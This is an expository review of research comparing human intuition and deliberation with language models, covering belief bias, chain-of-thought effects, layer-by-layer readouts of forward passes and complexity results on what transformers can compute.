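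People and models both judged arguments much more accurately when belief and logic agreed. Statistics in the preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) imply that Chinchilla judged 75 percent of arguments correctly when the two agreed and 44 percent when they conflicted. Accuracy fell from 85 to 27 percent for a mid-sized PaLM 2, and from 92 to 50 percent for a PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the mid-sized model was mostly going by belief. As in the 1983 experiments, the largest error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was true.

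Even among arguments of the same type, the individual arguments that people found harder were also harder for the models. The models also tended to favour one answer less strongly on arguments that took people longer, although this relation was only just statistically significant for these arguments.

For Wason's card task, the researchers wrote realistic rules, such as that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute, and arbitrary ones, such as that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall. The slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, solved the realistic rules an estimated 38 percent of the time and the arbitrary ones 16 percent. The models also did better on realistic rules, but they beat the people overall and made different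 errors. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, as Wason and Evans had noticed. Models did this less often, but they more often turned over a card to which the rule does not apply, such as the soft drink when the rule concerns people drinking alcohol. Part of this difference depends on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues also had models write a chain of thought before choosing cards. A strong model then became fairly accurate even on arbitrary and nonsense rules. This worked only in some cases, and best when the prompt contained worked examples of the exact reasoning required, so the model may have been following the steps it was shown. Other experiments test whether written steps cause such improvements. The researchers conclude that one network can give both biased and consistent answers without a separate reasoning module. This finding,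 like the overlap in brain scans, is compatible with two kinds of thinking.

### Belief bias in more recent models

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on 160 arguments. Six models judged more than 95 percent of them correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6 percent. The researchers measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when belief and logic agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 points. Four of the best models were below 2 points, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had 46.9. A Qwen model that reasons at length before answering still had 28.0, while a related model that answers directly had −7.9.

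That last comparison may not show that reasoning made belief bias worse, because the set of arguments was unbalanced. Half of the arguments used invented words ("All blargs are zimons"), and the researchers counted conclusions about blargs as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in which belief and logic "agree" are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 in which they "conflict". A program that answered "invalid" every time would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points without having any beliefs.

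The study also reports how often each model accepted valid and invalid arguments. Together with the counts above, these rates give the size of the gap that would appear if belief had no influence.

| Model | Reported bias | Gap expected without any influence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | about 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | about 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning version | 28.0 | about 30 |
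| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | about 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8 | below 1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, direct version | −7.9 | about −10 |

The small Llama accepted only 16 percent of the valid arguments, and this strictness explains nearly all of its score. The reasoning version of Qwen was also far too strict. It accepted 43 percent of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones, so its 28 points are not evidence that belief swayed it. Belief does seem to have swayed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the larger Llama, by roughly ten points each.

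In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of modest size on 2,780 English arguments, with equal numbers of valid and invalid, plausible and implausible ones. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its belief bias, so a model with 90 percent accuracy and a 20-point bias scores 72. The models averaged 58 when they answered directly and 72 with a chain of thought, though Mistral-7B improved only from 30 to 34. Written reasoning reduced belief bias in these models but left a good deal of it. Intervening in their inner layers raised the average score to 97.

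There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a version of Wason's task, they did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about how common certain words are, they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

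### When more reasoning makes answers worse

People do worse at some tasks when they think them through in words. For example, a witness who describes a face may have more trouble recognizing it later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation hurts people's performance.

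Chain of thought lowered scores significantly on three of the tasks: picking up the hidden rules behind strings of letters from examples, recognizing faces, and learning categories that follow a pattern with exceptions. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, between GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Because these are different models, the chain of thought may not account for the whole drop. Results on the other three tasks were mixed.

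Liu and colleagues expect a chain of thought to worsen a model's answers when thinking worsens people's answers for a reason that also applies to models. For example, faces and statistical patterns are hard for both people and models to put into words. But if people fail because their working memory is too limited, a model that can reread its whole text need not fail. On this account, people and models make similar errors because of the task, and findings about people can predict a model's results only where the two share a limitation.

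Other researchers have also found that extended thinking can hurt models on puzzles. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions about common sense, reports that it helped models work out what a speaker really wanted, but led them to abandon a correct first answer on some questions about everyday physics and ambiguous wording. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests models on what other people believe, longer reasoning was associated with failure, and models did best with a moderate amount. Harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, but limiting the length of the reasoning also helped, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

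Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether nudges could influence six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they shopped in a simulated online grocery. Each of 3,600 agents chose one product from each of six categories. Some saw an ordinary shop, some found a product already selected, and others saw a cue meant to work through social influence. Dual-process accounts of such nudges hold that preselection acts on intuition and social influence acts on deliberation. With more reasoning, the agents were on average less likely to accept the preselected product but more likely to follow the social cue.

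This fits the dual-process prediction well, but the fit depends on the classification, and a model could weigh a social cue more heavily only because a longer text mentions it more often. The average also hides differences between models. Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mainly in each company's larger model and strengthened the effect of the social cue mainly in the smaller ones.

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, to prefer either intuitive or deliberate answers. They assembled 2,000 questions on ten cognitive heuristics, such as relying too much on the first price one sees, and gave each question one answer of each kind. An expert wrote the first examples, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of them. The deliberate answers were at first much longer,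 so models trained on them might have learned merely to write more. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o even out the lengths, to about 82 tokens for the intuitive answers and 84 for the deliberate ones.

Models trained on the deliberate style did better at arithmetic and at symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. Models trained on the intuitive style did better on common-sense questions and gave shorter answers. Seven models trained on mixtures of the two styles fell in between, and their accuracy changed steadily with the mixture. The single-process view would predict this gradual change, but training on mixed examples could easily produce it whatever the underlying mechanism. The experiment varied the style of the training answers, not directly the amount of computation, so "intuitive" here means that a model writes like someone following a hunch.

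### Whether similar errors mean similar processes

Some of the models' errors are less like people's than they first appear. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* separated wrong answers that follow a known human bias from other wrong answers. Most of the models' wrong answers did not follow a human bias. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, which were 21.7 percent of all its answers. A researcher who counts only right and wrong answers could miss that models and people fail the same questions in different ways. Hagendorff and colleagues avoided this by counting the tempting error separately. On the card task, Lampinen and colleagues looked at which cards the models chose and found that their mistakes differed from people's.

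Where the errors do match, a model may have memorized the puzzles. Both groups wrote new questions for this reason. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to prices it had never seen together, so it was not repeating a remembered "10 cents". New numbers do not protect against a remembered method, however. Hagendorff and colleagues put solved puzzles of the same type into GPT-3's prompt and watched how fast it improved:

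- On the machine puzzles, correct answers rose from 2 to 92 percent after two examples. Repeating the time given in the question is enough.
- On the lily-pad puzzles, they rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven examples. The answer is the total time minus one day.
- On the bat-and-ball puzzles, they rose from 0 to 78 percent after 30 examples. The answer is the total price minus the stated difference, divided by two.

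A model that met enough such puzzles during training could have learned the same formulas. The preprint calls this likely for ChatGPT, but notes that it explains less about the questions with false assumptions, which vary too much for one formula. Memory could explain the newer models' correct answers as well as the older models' errors, and people's quick correct answers could also come from memory. Using invented words in arguments guards against remembered content, since a model can't have read whether blargs are zimons. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the ordinary and invented versions of 99 percent of the arguments, and a small Llama model did so on 76 percent. Models could still be relying on remembered forms of argument, which logic textbooks list.

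A model could also copy human errors without having seen the particular question. Its training text contains a great deal of bad reasoning by people, and a program that predicts text should predict the bad reasoning too. Models do pick up attitudes in this way. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that ChatGPT's ratings of people who decide by intuition or by deliberation differed from human participants' ratings by only about half a point on an 11-point scale. ChatGPT presumably learned its preference for deliberation from what people write.

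Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied the bias from human text, or that people and models may have acquired it independently because it is useful. Most of what people encounter and write is believable, so leaning towards believable conclusions helps in guessing what comes next. The card task gives a slight reason to doubt simple copying, because the models made the most common human error less often than people did. The researchers propose changing the training text to see whether the bias changes with it, but they have not done so.

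Errors on questions with a false assumption have another possible explanation. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) point out that people rarely answer a question by disputing it. A model trained on ordinary writing will therefore tend to give an answer, and it could do so without having missed the false assumption.

Hagendorff and Fabi also tested whether GPT-3 was just bad at arithmetic. They removed "more than" from the bat-and-ball puzzles, so that subtracting one price from the other gave the right answer, and GPT-3 got all of them right. It got 98 percent of the lily-pad puzzles right when nothing in them doubled or tripled. So GPT-3 could do the arithmetic, and in the original puzzles it was correctly solving an easier problem than the one it was given, as people often do when they rely on a heuristic. This is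 the best evidence that GPT-3 resembles people in more than its final answers, although it shows only which calculation matches the model's output, not how the model chose it.

A model's size or general ability could also explain its error rates, without two modes of thinking. The rise of the tempting error from small to large GPT-3 models fits this idea, but its sudden fall does not, and training evidently matters more than size. According to the preprint, OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by giving davinci-003 further training for conversation. The two are therefore probably about the same size, yet the newer model answered 59 percent of the puzzles correctly and the older one 5 percent. Among the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B showed more than twice the bias of a Llama with 8 billion weights, but GPT-OSS, with 20 billion, showed almost none.

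General ability is harder to rule out. In the same study, more accurate models had less belief bias (rank correlation −0.57), partly because a model that gets everything right can't show any bias. To separate ability from mode of thinking, researchers need to hold the model fixed and change only how much it computes before answering. Hagendorff and colleagues did this by forbidding ChatGPT-4 to explain itself, which lowered its score by about eight points.

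## A single pass through the network as a counterpart of intuition

When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 not to explain its answers, it had to respond in a handful of forward passes, without written steps. Many researchers regard such a pass as a network's intuition. If they are right, a pass should share the defining features of human intuition, which are autonomy and independence from working memory. Both seem to fit a pass viewed from outside, but researchers who have examined the processing between layers have found more going on than the comparison suggests.

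### Who makes the comparison

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), has made the comparison for years. In 2017 he suggested that deep learning captures System 1 abilities fairly well and System 2 abilities, such as planning and imagining counterfactuals, less well. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) repeats the idea, and *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) reports a talk in which he argued that existing AI systems are most similar to System 1. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), he and Anirudh Goyal proposed building machines that combine the two kinds of computation. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun wrote that deep learning did best on perception and other System 1 tasks, and that its use on tasks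 needing a deliberate sequence of steps was in its infancy.

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun (2024) argues that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct, and that capturing the rest of the mind also takes explicit, symbolic processes. In his version of dual-process theory, intuition grows out of repeated experience, uses knowledge that people cannot put into words, follows statistical patterns and similarity, and needs neither step-by-step control nor much working memory. His theory does not rest on speed. Most of his evidence is behavioural. For example, in a test of predicting what a person with a false belief will do, a model was right 74.5 percent of the time and people 82.7 percent. Such scores are evidence of a behavioural counterpart of intuition at most, and Sun addresses the objection that a model might behave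 intuitively without having intuition.

The claim that whole AI systems work like intuition has become harder to defend since reasoning models arrived. Lee (2026) reports in *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* that in July 2026 Ed Chi of Google DeepMind described the move from System 1 pattern recognition to System 2 reasoning as AI's next milestone. The narrower claim that a single pass on its own works like intuition still stands.

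Some companies now sell models on that basis. In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it calls a "System One model". Jev reads a text and a list of questions and returns a choice, a score or a probability for each question, but it cannot write text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives its response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. In its *Introduction*, TypeSafe AI advises customers to treat each question as a "gut-check determination", the kind a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to break up anything that needs longer reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), sides with those who prefer the plainer name "decision models".

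Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, surveys System 1 models, which he defines as models that go straight from an input to a structured decision in one pass or a few. He uses the label as an analogy and makes no claim about mechanism. He also calls ordinary language models such as GPT-4 "quintessential System 2 machines", because they write one token after another. Sun groups the same models with intuition, based on what happens within a pass rather than on the loop that runs the passes one after another. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead separates fast from slow processing by length, counting an immediate reply or a short chain of thought as fast and a long chain as slow. That division is a matter of degree, and it leaves open whether the pass itself resembles intuition.

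### A likeness partly inherited

Psychologists described intuition as a kind of neural network long before language models existed. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky divided the mind into a conscious rule interpreter, which follows explicit instructions, and an intuitive processor. He modelled the intuitive processor as a network of simple units that stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them. Connectionism is the approach of explaining the mind with such networks.

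Steven Sloman drew on this distinction in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996), the source of the parallel-competitive theory that Evans and Stanovich reject. His associative system relies on similarity and past co-occurrence, as the neural networks of the time did, while his rule-based system manipulates symbols. As evidence for two systems, he cited cases in which a person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion.

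Today's networks descend from the ones that Smolensky and Sloman had in mind, so a language model's resemblance to Sloman's associative system is partly built into his theory. The comparison is still informative because Evans and Stanovich's definition of intuition was not based on networks. The likeness counts as a discovery only if a single pass through the network fits that definition.

### What fits

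In a single pass, each layer processes all the tokens of the text in parallel and tracks thousands of properties of each. The amount of computation is set in advance and doesn't increase for harder questions. The network also learned its responses by exposure to a vast amount of text, much as people pick up regularities without studying them. But parallel processing usually accompanies intuition and doesn't define it, and people can also deliberate with skills they learned by exposure.

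Autonomy matters more. Once a pass begins, it runs through to the last layer, and nothing in the network can pause it, extend it or start another. This is close to what Evans and Stanovich mean by autonomy. A pass also has no memory that it can write to and then read at any later point. A person working out 17 × 24 can set aside 340, the product of 17 and 20, and return to it, whereas a layer can only send its results to later layers.

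Models that answer in a single pass also have some of the expected strengths and weaknesses. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave Jev and two open models the same 37 sets of questions, taking one answer per pass from the open models. Jev did best where a decision rests on the gist of a short text. It judged whether film reviews were favourable with 96.5 percent accuracy and picked the most likely continuation of an everyday scene with 95.5 percent. Its accuracy was only 35 percent on short mystery stories, which require close reading and several steps of reasoning. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole, Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get round a hole. The open model Qwen failed in the same way.

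On a large collection of exam questions, however, Jev did better on those heavy in calculation than on the rest, the opposite of what one would expect from intuition. The two open models did not show this pattern. Deußer and colleagues ruled out shallow memorization as the cause but could not rule out that Jev had learned particular questions with their answers. TypeSafe AI has not published its training data, so the result is only weak evidence for or against the comparison.

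A pass differs from human intuition in that it takes a fixed amount of computation, while people's quick answers come faster to some questions than to others and slow down on conflict items. The small network that Forst and Glöckner fitted to people's choices is more like people in this respect, because it needs more rounds to settle when the evidence conflicts. A pass could still resemble human thinking if some questions use more of its layers than others, but testing this requires a way to see what the layers are doing.

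### Reading an answer before the pass is over

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and adds to those numbers at every layer. If h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ, then h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + f(h(ℓ−1)), where f is that layer's computation. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a table of weights to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

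Because every layer adds to the same list, a researcher can apply the final step after an earlier layer to estimate what the network would answer if it had to stop there. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this method, the intermediate-layer readout or "logit lens", in 2020.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the middle layers may arrange information in a form that the final step was not made for, and that the method finds correlations, not causes. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the readout shows what information is present at a layer but not what the model goes on to use. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the end, and information that matters later may never rank first.

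Studies of this kind agree that the layers do different work in order. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and describes one account with four phases. The network first assembles tokens into meaningful units, then builds up features of the text, then gathers these into candidates for the next token, and finally suppresses irrelevant features. A person's intuition may also have stages that nobody notices, so the order alone does not count against the comparison. It would count against the comparison if the network favoured the tempting answer at one stage and the correct answer at a later one, because something like Kahneman's default and correction would then be taking place inside what is supposed to be intuition.

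### Springfield or Chicago

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for that sequence in 18 language models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million weights, 12 layers) to Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights, 126 layers). They used versions from before training for conversation, because that training can shift probability to words unrelated to the answer. They also used two models that classify images. The questions came from six domains.

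| Domain | Example | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | "The capital of Illinois is": Springfield, not Chicago | Typing of 56 people |
| Capitals, recognition | The same, with both cities on offer | Choices of 41 people |
| Animals | A whale is a mammal, not a fish | Mouse movements of 108 people |
| Gender | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother is a woman, not a man | None |
| Short arguments | "Valid" or "invalid", when belief suggests the other verdict | From Lampinen and colleagues |
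| Distorted pictures | One of 16 kinds of object | From an earlier study |

The text domains also contained control items without a strongly tempting wrong answer. For example, few people are drawn to Marseille as the capital of France.

At each layer, Hu and colleagues took the readout's probability for the correct answer and for the tempting one, and computed the log-odds:

Δ(ℓ) = log p(correct) − log p(tempting)

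A positive value means that the correct answer is ahead at layer ℓ. From these values they derived two measures. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end, or the last layer if it never does. "Change of mind" measures how far the readout recovers from its strongest lean towards the tempting answer. If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer and m is negative, then

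change of mind = min(0, Δ(last layer)) − m

and otherwise it is zero. The minimum is there so that a model gets no extra credit for ending up very sure of the correct answer.

Three imaginary six-layer models show how this works for Illinois. The numbers are invented, but Hu and colleagues found all three patterns.

| Δ at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
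| Small model | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Mid-sized model | 0.1 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Large model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

At layer 3 of the mid-sized model, Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield, since e² is about 7.4. By layer 6, Springfield is more than four times as probable as Chicago. The small model gives Chicago the higher probability throughout and answers wrongly, while the large model favors Springfield from the start.

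In the capitals recall task, GPT-2 behaved like the small model, OLMo-2 13B like the mid-sized one and Llama 3.1 405B like the large one. On control items, all three had the correct answer ahead at every layer. Across the five text domains, the models generally took longer to settle on an answer when there was a tempting one. In the capitals and animal domains, they also shifted more from one answer to another.

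The change-of-mind effect did not appear for gender or for the short arguments. In both cases the correct answer took the lead later than on control items, but the readout showed no extra lean towards the tempting answer beforehand. The short arguments are an awkward exception because dual-process theories of reasoning got much of their early support from the conflict between belief and logic in such arguments. The effect appeared when the model had to retrieve a fact about the world that competed with a more prominent one, but not when it had to work out the answer from the text.

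The pattern also varies with model size. Mid-sized models had high change-of-mind scores even on control items, so some of their switching is not caused by a tempting wrong answer. The sequence of default and correction disappears in the largest models, which share the same design, so the design alone does not seem to produce it. These models look more like the people whom Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys call smart intuitors, whose first answer is already right.

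The log-odds may also make a lean toward one answer look more definite than it is, because they compare only two answers and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At an early layer, Chicago could be seven times as probable as Springfield while both have almost no chance of being the next word. Other studies suggest that this is common. In the models that Curth and colleagues examined, words of the right type became readable only about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Hu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of their analysis with a readout that learns a correction for each layer. This addresses the concern about format but not the problem of comparing only two answers.

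Their other experiment tested whether the layers help predict how people behave. For each question they had human accuracy and, depending on the task, response times, use of the backspace key or how far the mouse strayed towards the wrong answer. They first predicted these using only the final layer's uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer. Then they added one of 14 measures drawn from all the layers, such as change of mind or the layer at which uncertainty fell most, and checked whether the prediction improved.

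It often did, for pictures as well as text, and also when they started from a middle layer instead of the last. But results varied widely between models, measures and tasks, and many of the measures explained almost none of the differences between questions. Larger models were better predictors for the choice between two capitals and for the short arguments, but worse for the animals.

Questions that take a network more layers to settle tend, to some extent, to be ones that people find hard. This is a real likeness that nobody trained the models to have, but it does not require two processes in either people or networks. If one capital is less familiar than another, people will hesitate over it and the correct answer will emerge late in a network, whatever the mechanism. Hu and colleagues also ask whether a pass is more like one person's thinking or an average over a population. If it is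 more like an average, a late switch from Chicago to Springfield need not correspond to any individual's change of mind.

### Late corrections, in both directions

Later studies with the same readout have found competition between answers in other tasks. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a 28-layer model prompted to avoid a particular word. The word had almost no probability up to about layer 21. Its probability then rose until about layer 25, after which it fell if the model went on to avoid the word and kept rising if the model went on to use it. An instruction can therefore suppress a likely response within a single pass, a function that dual-process theories assign to deliberation. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, this suppression would still count as autonomous, since no decision within the network started it.

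The readout can also change from right to wrong in later layers. Curth and colleagues describe earlier work in which the prompt contained misleading examples and the readout was most accurate at the middle layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the readout to find the layer at which a model counting characters suppresses the correct number. Some people also abandon a correct first answer in the two-response test. Because later layers sometimes correct and sometimes spoil the work of earlier ones, a pass does not divide neatly into a biased stage and a rational one.

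### Several steps of inference in one pass

If a single pass only matched patterns, it should fail at questions whose answer depends on an intermediate result. Curth and colleagues tested this with short family stories. In one, Kenneth's wife Stella has a son, Gregory, and Gregory has a son, Jim. Jim has a brother, Adrian, and Adrian has a brother, Juan. The model then has to complete "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with one word, "grandson". The stories had chains of 2 to 10 relations. The test covered several model families, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

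The smaller models did badly, and their layers worked similarly on short and long chains. In some of the larger models, the correct word appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. So although every question takes the same amount of computation, some seem to use more of the layers. The evidence was clearer in models that the researchers had trained on the task.

To get beyond correlation, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story and copied the numbers for a single word, at a single layer, from the original run into the altered one. If this restores the original answer, those numbers carried the relevant information. With longer chains, the models generally began combining information from different words at an earlier layer and did so over more layers. The stories take somewhat fewer steps to solve than their chains suggest, since a brother's brother adds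 nothing new. For example, Juan's relation to Kenneth is settled once Jim turns out to be a grandson.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Between "Dallas" and "Austin", the researchers found internal features that represent Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the Texas step. They also found a weaker route directly from Dallas to Austin, which means the model used both two-step reasoning and association. Their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

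The most striking case comes from chess, where people deliberate by looking ahead. Leela Chess Zero normally pairs a network with a search program that tries out lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, choosing a move in one pass. In positions where the network identified a single best line, a simple program that read the network's internal numbers predicted the best move two turns later with 92 percent accuracy. Altering the numbers for the squares involved in those later moves disrupted the network's choice unusually strongly.

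Evans and Stanovich treat mental simulation and the use of working memory as defining features of deliberation. In Leela's network, something like simulation happens without any memory that lasts beyond the pass. Defenders of the comparison can reply that a chess master also sees a few moves ahead at a glance, and that the experiment shows the network representing one good continuation, not comparing several. Even so, the two features are less closely linked in a network than they are supposed to be in people.

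The way language models do arithmetic looks more like intuition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no general procedure for adding or multiplying in the language models they examined. Instead, they found many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. No one unit is reliable, but together they usually single out the right answer. These are heuristics in the psychologists' sense, except that the network combines a great many of them at once.

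Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, another computed its final digit from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Wason and Evans had found a similar mismatch between how people made their choices in the card task and how they explained them.

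Each inner step in a pass has to happen early enough for the next one to follow, a limit that working memory does not set for people. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The models identified John Lennon in the early layers and looked up his wife in later ones. Sometimes the name seemed to arrive too late, after the layers that stored the fact about his wife. The researchers copied the numbers from a late layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there. In up to 66 percent of the cases the model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. They tried many copies for each question, so luck may account for some of the successes. In the rest, the network had the knowledge it needed but had already passed the layers that held it.

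## Repeated computation as a counterpart of deliberation

A model may identify the performer of "Imagine" too late in a pass through its layers to look up his wife. If it writes down "John Lennon", it can try again, because the next pass starts at the first layer with the name in its input. Repeated passes help in the same way with any problem that needs more sequential steps than a network has layers. Theorists have worked out how much they help, so the comparison with deliberation is based on more than both being slow.

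### Thirty swaps among five cups

Somebody hides a ball under one of five cups in a row, then swaps two cups at a time, 30 times. To follow the ball, a viewer remembers its position and updates it after every swap. This takes 30 small steps, and each can start only after the previous one is finished.

A group of helpers who have the list of swaps can finish sooner, because two swaps in a row have the same effect as one rearrangement. If the first exchanges the cups in positions 1 and 2, and the second exchanges those in positions 2 and 3, a ball that starts at 1 ends at 3, a ball at 2 ends at 1, and a ball at 3 ends at 2. So 15 helpers can each merge one pair of neighbouring swaps at the same time, leaving 15 rearrangements. Another round leaves 8, since one rearrangement has no partner, and three more rounds leave 4, 2 and 1. The helpers need 5 rounds instead of 30 steps, although together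 they do almost as much work (29 merges).

The layers of a transformer work much like these rounds. The network processes all the tokens in parallel within a layer, but it computes the layers one after another. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reviews a 2024 proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that makes the comparison precise. They used a standard model of parallel computing, in which many machines with small memories calculate separately and exchange messages between rounds. A wide enough transformer with R + 1 layers can compute whatever these machines compute in R rounds, and the machines can imitate a transformer of L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L.

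Each doubling of the list adds a round, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Because the number of layers is fixed, a network that easily handles 30 swaps will run out of rounds on a long enough list, unless there is a better method than merging in pairs. There is such a method for four cups, and it takes a fixed number of rounds however long the list is. Nobody has found one for five cups, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any that circuits can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

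### What one pass can compute, and what a chain adds

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, using gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1). The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NC1, which contains the five-cup problem, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the length. The class P, which includes both, contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length.

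In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared these classes with what a fixed-depth transformer can do on an input of length n after writing a given number of steps.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also the cup problem, and any other task of tracking a fixed set of states |
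| About n² | Also whether one place can be reached from another along one-way roads |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof that a chain of thought adds power has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the transformer writes records one action of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get that position, finds the machine's previous visit there, and reads off what it wrote. The proof uses a slightly idealized transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal remark that running so many passes of a large model is probably impractical.

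Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result by having the transformer calculate one gate of a circuit per token, so T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. They also explain why a very short chain hardly helps. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible chains of 20 tokens, and for an input of a million tokens, a large enough network can try them all in a single pass.

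Some of these results depend on unproved assumptions. The claim that one pass cannot solve the five-cup problem assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. In their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as unknown whether TC0 is even smaller than P. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a somewhat stronger version of a known lower bound on the size of TC0 circuits would prove that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but as of August 2026 nobody had published one.

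Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. Those proofs concern how many additions and multiplications a certain function requires. They do not show that any problem requires many rounds, so the assumption behind the cup example remains unproved.

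Part of the gap between one pass and a written chain can be proved without unproven assumptions. Real networks round their numbers to a fixed number of digits. Li and colleagues proved that with such rounding, one pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is like TC0 but without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A network that writes a chain can do this by going through the string and writing, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

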